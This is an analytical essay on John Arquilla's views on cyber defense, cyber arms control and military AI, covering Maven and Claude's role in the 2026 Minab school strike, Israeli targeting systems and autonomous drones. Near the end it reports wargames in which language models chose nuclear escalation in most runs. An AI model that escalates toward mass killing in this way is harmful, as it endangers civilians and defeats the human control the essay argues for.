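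Arquilla's lesson for soldiers is that they give away information as well as collect it, because their phone apps transmit their location. As in his work on swarming, he complains that armies add new technology without reorganizing. He told Military Times that the Marines had come closest to Bitskrieg.

Reviewers mostly accepted the diagnosis, but the Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Bitskrieg*, by the military historian Nicholas Sambaluk, disputes some of the history. Sambaluk finds it odd that Arquilla says so little about the enthusiasts of the 1920s, who also promised that new machines would make wars quicker and cheaper. The Second World War turned out very differently. He adds that the Germans saw their early victories as a traditional war of movement that used new technology well. If so, blitzkrieg was less of a break with the past than Arquilla's analogy requires, and armies that add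 new tools gradually may not be making such a mistake.

Samuel objects that Arquilla wants armies to depend completely on networks he admits nobody has secured. This is a serious problem for the whole book, because Bitskrieg can only be as effective as the defense of those networks.

### Encrypt, split and keep moving

Most organizations protect their data with a barrier of firewalls and antivirus programs around their systems. These defenses rely largely on recognizing known threats, so new attacks often get through. Arquilla compares them to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the Germans went around in 1940. He would instead assume that intruders will get in, and would make sure they find nothing they can use.

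In *The best way to protect against 'strategic' cybercrime?* (2021), a commentary for Fortune, Arquilla gives the procedure:

1. Encrypt the data strongly.
2. Break it into parts.
3. Store the parts in different places in the cloud, meaning on other organizations' computers.
4. Keep moving them.

Arquilla's slogan is "Data at rest are data at risk." He also proposes using what he calls the fog, though he defines it inconsistently. In the Fortune article, it lies outside an organization's own servers, between the cloud and the systems that produce data. In *Bitskrieg*, it is the spare and little-mapped areas of an organization's own systems.

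Encryption provides most of the protection. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine testing a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. A thief who copies a properly encrypted file therefore cannot read it or sell its contents. Moving the data adds less protection, because it can frustrate an intruder who needs weeks to find the right file but not one who has already copied it.

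Splitting data among providers can make it harder to steal but easier to lose. If a file is split among ten providers, each reachable 99.9 percent of the time, and the owner needs all ten parts, the whole file is reachable 0.999¹⁰, or about 99.0 percent, of the time, assuming independent outages. The expected downtime rises from about nine hours a year to about 87. Storing spare parts solves this problem. For example, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can split a secret into ten parts so that any seven can rebuild it, while six reveal nothing about it. The Fortune article doesn't specify how to split the data.

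Someone must also hold the key and know where the parts are. An intruder who logs in with an employee's password sees what the employee sees, already decrypted. This weakens Arquilla's claim that his method would quickly reduce ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the owner pays. One of his main examples is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in which the attackers got in with a stolen password for an old remote-access account. Encryption would make it harder for such criminals to threaten to publish what they took, but they can lock a file without being able to read it. The owner can restore a locked file from a separate copy, and Arquilla does recommend cloud backups in Security Boulevard's *Author Q&A* (2021).

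Protecting machinery differs from protecting secret files because attackers can shut machinery down just by sending it commands. In December 2015 hackers did this to about 30 Ukrainian substations after taking over the power companies' controls. Protecting a power grid means checking who is giving the commands, separating the controls from the internet and keeping people who can operate the switches by hand.

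In Small Wars Journal's *Book Review* (2025), the Romanian special forces officer Ciprian Clipa praises Arquilla's account of the weaknesses but wants more cases to support his proposed remedy. The criticism is fair, because Arquilla calls his approach "infinitely superior" without comparing organizations that use it with others that don't. Part of the approach has become ordinary policy, though constant movement of data has not caught on in the same way. In his May 2021 order on cybersecurity, President Biden told federal agencies to encrypt their data and to stop trusting users merely because they were already inside the network.

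### The defense in 2026

In 2026 AI systems found software flaws much faster than companies could fix them. This strengthens Arquilla's case for assuming that intruders will get in. But the programs that encrypt, move and reassemble data have flaws too, and splitting data among many providers gives attackers more software to examine. Fixing flaws quickly and strictly limiting what each account can do therefore matter more than in 2021, and neither is part of his four steps.

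News about encryption was potentially worse for him. On December 2 the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some current encryption. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's cyber agency, told journalists a day later that the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The separate Anthropic research, published that Monday, concerned a theoretical quantum attack on the standards meant to replace today's encryption.

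Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that American, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The British agency, the NCSC, also advised urgent action. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too advised businesses to move quickly.

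Arquilla foresaw some of this. He told Cyber Talk that quantum computing would at first help defenders and later hackers, and he gave this as a reason to keep data moving. But moving data is a poor substitute for strong encryption, because spies can copy encrypted data now and read it years later, once the code is broken. *Bitskrieg* is sounder on this point, since Arquilla writes there that no system of storage and movement can replace strong encryption. If a code failed, splitting the data into parts would help most, provided the splitting method does not rely on the broken code and the thief has too few parts. Organizations also need to be able to replace an encryption algorithm quickly, which is harder when their data is scattered across many systems.

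### Arms control by behavior

Arquilla expects even good defenses to leave some dangers, so he also wants agreements between governments. Nuclear arms control relies on counting missiles and controlling the material for warheads. Nothing comparable exists for cyberweapons, because the same computers and much of the same software serve business, education and war, and anyone can copy a program. He therefore proposes behavior-based arms control, which lets countries have the technology but restricts how they use it. His rules would include no attacks on civilian infrastructure and no first use. He had applied the idea of no first use to cyberwar in a 1999 article on the ethics of information warfare.

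He models his proposal on the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Many countries could make such weapons, and nearly all have promised not to. The analogy is weaker than he suggests, because both treaties ban possession as well as use, and the chemical treaty has inspectors. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned only use, is closer to his proposal. Compliance has also been worse than his phrase "very successful" implies. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program after signing the 1972 convention, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining the chemical one. Still, most countries have neither built nor used biological or chemical weapons, and a cyber agreement that did as well would be worth having.

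Arquilla says the United States missed an early chance in the mid-1990s, when the Russians asked for a meeting of cyber specialists to discuss preventing hostile "incidents in cyberspace". He thinks they had in mind the agreements that keep rival navies from colliding or provoking each other at sea. A four-star admiral led the Russian delegation, which included a three-star officer, an international lawyer and leading information scientists. Arquilla told OODA Loop that the Americans sent "a handful of woolly professors", including himself.

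The Russians proposed agreements not to use information technology aggressively or against civilian targets. Arquilla found this sensible, as he recalls in *Moving Beyond the Cold War* (2015), and his report recommended further talks. The Pentagon "hooted down" the recommendation. Officials there thought the Russians were far behind and wanted to buy time. Arquilla's accounts differ on whether the Russians were behind. In 2015 he wrote that he sincerely doubted it, but in 2021 he told Security Boulevard that he had answered, "They'll catch up soon."

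Either way, the Pentagon's reasoning was poor. A country that is ahead but expects rivals to catch up has good reason to negotiate while it can still ask for favorable terms. But an agreement might not have changed what followed. The first big case after the meeting was Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American defense systems that began in 1998 and investigators linked to Russia. The intrusions were spying, which a ban on attacks would not have covered.

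### The US-China pact of 2015

In 2015 the United States and China were negotiating a ban on peacetime attacks against each other's critical infrastructure, such as power and communications. Litwak and King (2015), in *Arms Control in Cyberspace?*, called it potentially the first cyber arms control agreement. Arquilla welcomed it, but in Communications of the ACM (2015) he pointed out three flaws:

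- The pledge applied only in peacetime. A surprise attack that started a war would end the peacetime in which the pledge held, and armies depend on civilian networks that an enemy could call military targets.
- The ban did not cover spying, and breaking into a system to spy looks the same as breaking in to prepare an attack. A third country could also attack anonymously or frame someone else.
- The ban did little about the theft of intellectual property, which he considered a major part of strategic crime.

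He answered the first flaw with an idea from nuclear strategy, a "counterforce" doctrine under which each side would aim only at military targets. He argued that armed forces need only a small part of a country's critical infrastructure. That claim is hard to reconcile with his own warning that they depend heavily on civilian networks. A power station may supply both a base and a hospital, and an attacker may be unable to cut off just one. On the second flaw, he conceded that investigators must get better at identifying attackers, but he did not think this was a reason to give up. He also argued that "no first use" had caught on for nuclear weapons, although the United States has never adopted it as policy.

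The two governments made the most progress on his third complaint. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi each promised that their governments would not knowingly support the theft of intellectual property for commercial gain. ORF's *The US-China Cyber Agreement* reports that they welcomed a UN report on norms rather than signing a separate ban on infrastructure attacks. According to CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement*, the United States got almost everything it wanted except regular talks between the two militaries.

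The security firm FireEye counted far fewer Chinese intrusions by 2016, but the decline had begun in 2014, before China made the promise. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Samuel, summarizing a book by the journalist Nicole Perlroth, reports that President Trump's more aggressive approach to China ended the arrangement early. The promise may have restrained China for a while, probably because the United States was threatening sanctions. This is modest support for behavior-based control, and it suggests that such promises need to be backed by penalties.

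### Verification, attribution and bad faith

In *Resistance Is Not Futile*, a paper for the US Air War College, Rogers (2010) explains why inspectors could not police cyberweapons. A program for managing computers remotely lets its user copy files or shut machines down, so the same program can be used for office work, spying or attack. Inspection would also make the weapons less useful, because a country that sees how one works can repair the flaw it exploits or copy the idea. Rogers concludes that monitoring a treaty could start an arms race.

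Behavior-based control avoids much of this because nobody has to count or inspect programs, but it still requires knowing who did what. Burgers and Robinson note in *Keep Dreaming* that attackers can imitate one another's methods. Attribution has improved since Rogers wrote, and the United States now regularly names the foreign units it holds responsible, but convincing other countries is harder when the evidence is secret. Lawfare, a national security law site, raised another difficulty with the proposed pact with China. Governments check on their rivals partly by breaking into their systems, so a ban on intrusions that might prepare an attack could also ban the means of checking.

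Christopher Ford, an American arms control specialist, doubted the motives behind the proposals. In *The Trouble with Cyber Arms Control* (2010), he argued that Russia and China define "information security" much more broadly than Americans do. Russia's official doctrine of 2000 listed the "uncontrolled expansion of the foreign mass media" among the threats to the country. China's rules banned online content that spread rumors or damaged the state's honor. A treaty against "information weapons" could therefore give governments a legal argument for censorship. Ford compared such a treaty to a Russian and Chinese proposal to ban weapons in space, which would have stopped American missile defenses there but let both countries keep their ground-based antisatellite weapons.

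Arquilla replied to suspicions about Russia that by 2015 it was plainly not making its proposals out of fear. This answers the Pentagon, which thought the Russians were weak, but not Ford, who thought they wanted control over ideas. Arquilla's own proposals make Ford's worry more pressing. According to Samuel, *Bitskrieg* proposes to ban covert political warfare online, including misinformation, along with economic theft and preparations for sabotage. The Kremlin could easily describe foreign reporting on Russia as covert political warfare. A narrower ban on damaging power, water and hospital systems would avoid most of this danger.

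Ford saw possible value in a norm against especially indiscriminate attacks, in cooperation on tracing attackers, and in stating clearly that the laws of war apply to computers. His position is fairly close to the narrow version of Arquilla's idea. The two men differ most over criminals and other hackers who do not work for a state. Arquilla told Cyber Talk that a widely signed convention would take away these hackers' havens, but that would work only if the governments protecting them kept their word.

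### The UN norms

The United Nations has since adopted something like the narrow version. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary peacetime norms. One is that states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure through cyber operations that violate international law. The attack on the Ukrainian grid came about five months later. In June 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that the United States and Britain blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine around the world and cost companies billions of dollars. A new round of UN talks on how international law applies to cyber operations broke down that month.

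Diplomacy on cyber norms recovered, but behavior improved less. All UN members endorsed the norms in 2021, and in July 2025 they agreed to set up a permanent forum to continue the work from 2026. But in December 2025 hackers attacked Polish wind and solar farms and a large heating plant. No inspectors or automatic penalties enforce the norms, but governments can cite them as an agreed standard when they accuse one another.

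The most worrying case so far is that of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that has not caused a blackout. In February 2024 American agencies warned that it had broken into US energy, water, transport and communications networks, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis, because the targets had little value for ordinary spying. China denied involvement. If the agencies are right, the case illustrates the second flaw Arquilla identified in 2015, which is that intruders can prepare an attack on civilian infrastructure without clearly breaking a norm that forbids only the damage.

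## Autonomous weapons, AI targeting and arms control

Arquilla treats artificial intelligence much as he treats cyberweapons. He wants armed forces to use it in battle, opposes relying on it to bomb an enemy's homeland, and wants international agreements to limit it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Between 2011 and 2026, Arquilla called for restrictions on such weapons, but not for a general ban.

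### From blaming inertia to asking for limits

In 2011 Arquilla wrote that a well-blended force of humans and intelligent machines could fight both effectively and ethically. Its doctrine would be swarming, and he thought perhaps only organizational inertia was delaying it. He blamed part of the delay on self-interest, such as pilots' fear that robots would replace them. He mentioned that robots might kill civilians by mistake, but gave this little weight in his conclusion.

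Arquilla was more troubled by military robots in 2015 than he had been four years earlier. Writing in Communications of the ACM, he asked how a machine would tell soldiers from civilians, or recognize that a wounded enemy was trying to surrender. He also feared that robots could be hacked. Iran claimed to have taken over an American drone in 2011 and landed it safely, and an enemy who could do this on a large scale might turn a robot force against its owners. A 2013 UN report had called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots, but Arquilla thought an arms race had already begun. He proposed an international conference on robotic arms control. He doubted that anyone could stop these weapons from spreading, and asked that they at least obey the laws of war "like their human counterparts."

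The laws of war set a demanding minimum. An attacker must distinguish civilians from fighters, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take feasible precautions. Better sensors may help distinguish civilians from fighters, but weighing harm against advantage depends on the target's military value in a particular battle. Nobody can punish a robot, so the duty has to fall on the people who build and deploy it.

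In *Bitskrieg* (2021), urgency was again the main theme. Arquilla expected battles between advanced armies to be extremely fast and full of AI-guided weapons, and he complained that the military implications of AI had received too little attention for far too long.

Arquilla's emphasis has therefore moved back and forth more than his view has. In 2026 he returned to both the mixed force he wrote about in 2011 and the arms control he wrote about in 2015. But his assessment of the Pentagon changed. In 2011 he thought it was too slow to adopt intelligent machines, and by 2026 he thought it was adopting them eagerly for the wrong purpose.

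### Air power with better computers

Arquilla (2026), in *The Troubled American Way of War*, argues that the United States has fixated on strategic air power, nuclear weapons and computational analysis, to the detriment of effective innovation. His criticism of computational analysis is compatible with his career-long focus on information, because knowing more than the enemy is different from calculating more. In Vietnam, the Pentagon kept detailed statistics on enemy dead and still misjudged how long the enemy would fight.

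The war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, combined air power with computational analysis. Arquilla (2026, *In Iran, air power fails America once again*) conceded that AI had greatly improved the campaign's "throughput", meaning its scale, scope and tempo. He argued that this made little strategic difference, because an enemy under bombing can disperse and hide what matters. After a month of bombing, Iran was still firing some missiles, using many drones and threatening shipping with mines. Arquilla made the same argument in an August essay for Noema magazine (2026, *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*), where he compared the Pentagon's hopes for AI to the American general Billy Mitchell's promise in the 1920s that bombers could shut down an enemy's industry.

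Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, thinks it succeeded. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites his statement that American forces met their military objectives in under forty days by degrading Iran's ability to project power. Arquilla instead judges the campaign by what Iran could still do. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* objects to crediting or blaming air power alone, since the United States also used naval fires, a blockade, sanctions and diplomacy. That objection weakens both men's claims. The effect of AI is also hard to isolate, because nobody can observe the same campaign without it. The safest version of Arquilla's argument is that striking targets much faster did not remove the regime or its means of retaliation.

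### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Arquilla puts the toll at 150 dead, including 120 children. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the local prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils. The school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) show that three months before the strike, the school was walled off from the compound and there were people in front of the building.

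The software at issue is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines data from many sensors and databases, ranks possible targets and helps staff match weapons to them. Anthropic's language model Claude added a layer of reasoning. In Arquilla's account, the AI used data from before the school opened, people approved the strike, and nobody took the time to check recent satellite images. He calls this "a terrible man-machine failure."

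Investigators' reported findings support most of this, but they attribute the error more to people and databases than to the AI. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry held the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. The coordinates came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose records still listed the building as part of the compound. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noticed the change in 2019, but that the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blame people rather than the AI.

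Two later reports are harder to reconcile. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, says that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN, says that the targeting platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency." Both accounts may be true of different people or different parts of the system, but trusting the software too much and ignoring its correct warnings call for different remedies.

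The Pentagon's full report could settle this. In October, Crust News, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the Pentagon would withhold it at least until after the November 3 midterm elections, and that the report blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI. In September, a UN fact-finding mission had found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime, but the State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

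Arquilla blames the failure on the Air Force's obsession with tempo, and here he is less convincing. Tomahawks are mainly a Navy weapon, and the school was a fixed building that planners had years to check. Haste could still explain why they skipped the check while preparing about a thousand targets for one day. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes the more precise criticism that using outdated intelligence meant failing to take all feasible precautions. In 2015 Arquilla worried about Tomahawks killing the wrong people when the enemy eluded the missiles. At Minab the problem was the choice of target, which a more accurate missile would not have corrected.

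### How much time a decision gets

In the Noema essay, Arquilla supports the charge of haste with figures. He writes that an Air Force initiative called Dragon aims to hit 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. He puts the actual rate in the first weeks of the war at about 500 a day, or one every just under three minutes.

These figures are the average gaps between strikes. They equal the time spent on a decision only if one team handles every target, one after another. If *n* teams work in parallel and together handle *R* targets in a period of length *T*, each team has:

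time per target = *n* × *T* / *R*

Brennan's figures of over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and over 13,000 in 38 days allow a comparison. The twenty teams in the table are illustrative.

| Rate | One team | Twenty teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour (the goal) | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 a day (first day) | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 500 a day (Arquilla's figure) | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes |
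| 342 a day (38-day average) | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |

Planners also choose many fixed targets before a war starts, which gives them even more time. Arquilla's three-minute figure therefore cannot show that anyone rushed a particular decision.

However, having people work in parallel answers Arquilla's objection only if the army keeps enough of them, and armies buy these systems partly to save staff. In 2024 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which uses Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. About twenty people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If those twenty people each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

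Speed also has benefits that his essay mostly passes over. Brennan reports that, according to the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, AI has made American aircrews safer by cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A missile battery that moves every half hour will be gone if approval takes an hour. Ships may have only seconds to defend themselves against missiles, and Arquilla accepted an automatic gun for that purpose in 2015. These arguments do not apply to a building that has stood in one place for ten years. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defense institute RUSI, asks how quickly armed forces are trading deliberation for speed, and the answer should depend on the kind of target.

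### Deferring to the machine

More time helps only if people use it to question what the machine recommends, and Arquilla believes they tend not to. His 2015 article gives an early example from the Second World War, when pilots routinely handed control to the Norden bombsight for the final run to the target, although it missed by an average of a quarter of a mile.

Experiments partly support him. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. Many users also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Some Central Command staff reportedly made an error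 much like the first kind when they took the absence of a warning to mean that the data were current.

The subjects were students, though, and not everyone defers to AI. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew more. Training could therefore help, but brief training might increase over-reliance.

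Similar mistakes occurred in combat in Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified the aircraft, and later reviews criticized training that taught crews to trust the software. A human who sees only what the machine displays cannot provide much of a check. A reviewer at Minab who looked only at the outdated record would have had the same problem.

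Arquilla's other case is Gaza, where an Israeli system called the Gospel recommended targets for bombing. He infers from the tens of thousands of deaths that the people "in the loop" deferred to the algorithm. There is more direct evidence of such deference for Lavender, a separate system that flagged people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. It also reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although checks had found errors in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that analysts independently verified targets.

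According to the same officers, commanders sometimes permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If so, many people died because of a rule humans set, and closer review of the machine's recommendations would not have saved them. The death toll alone therefore does not show how much deference to the machine contributed.

### What Arquilla would allow and restrict

The Noema essay strongly supports autonomy on the battlefield. Ukrainian operators often guide several drones to an area and pick out targets, then let AI carry out the final attack. The AI can also take over when jamming cuts the radio link. Arquilla calls this "a quantum leap in tactical operations." He would like autonomous aircraft to fly beside human pilots, and cites a 2020 contest in which an AI named Falco beat an experienced F-16 pilot in five simulated dogfights. The simulation gave Falco exact information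 about its opponent's position, which real sensors often can't provide, so the result is better evidence of its flying skill than of its readiness for war.

A drone that needs no radio link is harder to jam, but its operator may be unable to call it back when civilians appear. In 2015 Arquilla raised the problem of telling civilians from soldiers, and the 2026 essay does not explain how the new drones solve it. The risk to civilians is lower when the target is a tank in an empty field than when it is a man in a town, which suggests limiting where such drones may operate and what they may attack.

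Arquilla worries most about nuclear weapons. He cites 21 simulated crises that Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran with three language models. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76 percent. Arquilla concludes that AI lacks moral abhorrence of nuclear war. The results are a good reason not to give such models launch authority, though their behavior in a game with no real victims may not predict how they would behave elsewhere.

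Arquilla proposes that all nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first and "hard-wire" that rule into any AI connected to systems that could authorize a launch. But a no-first-use rule allows retaliation, so an AI that mistook a false alarm for an incoming attack could still launch. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a computer's report of American missiles to be a false alarm. Keeping AI out of launch decisions entirely would deal with this danger better, and it would not require every nuclear power to accept no first use.

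For other weapons, Arquilla starts from Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, whose aim he summarizes as preventing lethal weapons that take humans out of the loop. He thinks everyone could agree to this for weapons of mass destruction, "surely" also for strategic bombing of civilian infrastructure, and perhaps for antisatellite weapons. He would leave AI free to defend computer networks, fleets and infrastructure. His proposal is narrower than the aim he attributes to the pope, since the Ukrainian drones he admires are lethal and sometimes finish the attack without a human.

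His own example also shows a gap in the bombing rule. A person approved the Minab strike, so requiring a human in the loop would have changed nothing. Requiring planners to check recent images of every fixed target, and to record who checked them, would have addressed the actual failure.

### A treaty ban and the alternatives

Campaigners for a treaty want to ban some or all autonomous weapons. Since 2021, for example, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning those that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. A ban would be clearer than Arquilla's case-by-case approach and would cover some of the battlefield drones he favors. It would not cover Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve. Critics who cite Minab as an argument for banning killer robots therefore also need a rule for software that advises humans.

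In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of CNAS drew on past agreements to argue that states are more likely to give up a weapon when its horror outweighs its military value. Agreements are also more likely to succeed if the forbidden act is clear, countries can tell whether others comply, and few countries need to agree. Compliance is hard to check for software because a government can alter the code after inspectors leave.

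By these conditions, Arquilla's nuclear proposal has the best prospects. Few countries have the weapons, their horror is obvious, and leaders have little use for a machine that can start a nuclear war by itself. Verification remains hard, and harder than his comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests, because inspectors can sample chemicals at a factory but cannot easily establish which program will run in a crisis. A ban on battlefield drones has the worst prospects, because they are cheap and useful, many countries make them, and the same drone may work with or without a human depending on a software setting. Arquilla is realistic in not seeking such a ban, though this leaves his 2015 worries about civilians to the ordinary laws of war.

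He also argues that a country that slows down alone will only help its rivals, so restraint must come through international agreement. This argument is plausible for systems that decide battles, but it is a poor reason to delay checks on targeting data, because verifying that a building is still a barracks gives the enemy no advantage.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva for more than a decade without producing a treaty. The talks are held under a convention on inhumane conventional weapons and work by consensus, so a single country can block a text. The current group of experts was to draft elements of an agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by the end of that year, but none was in force in early December. Outside Geneva, a resolution urging progress won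 broad support in a General Assembly committee in November 2025, passing 156 to 5, with the United States and Russia among the five against.

The United States and China have made some bilateral progress. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of their meeting. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's account said only that the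 two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Without a text, neither government can cite what the other promised, and "involved" could mean anything from carefully reviewing a decision to clicking to approve it.
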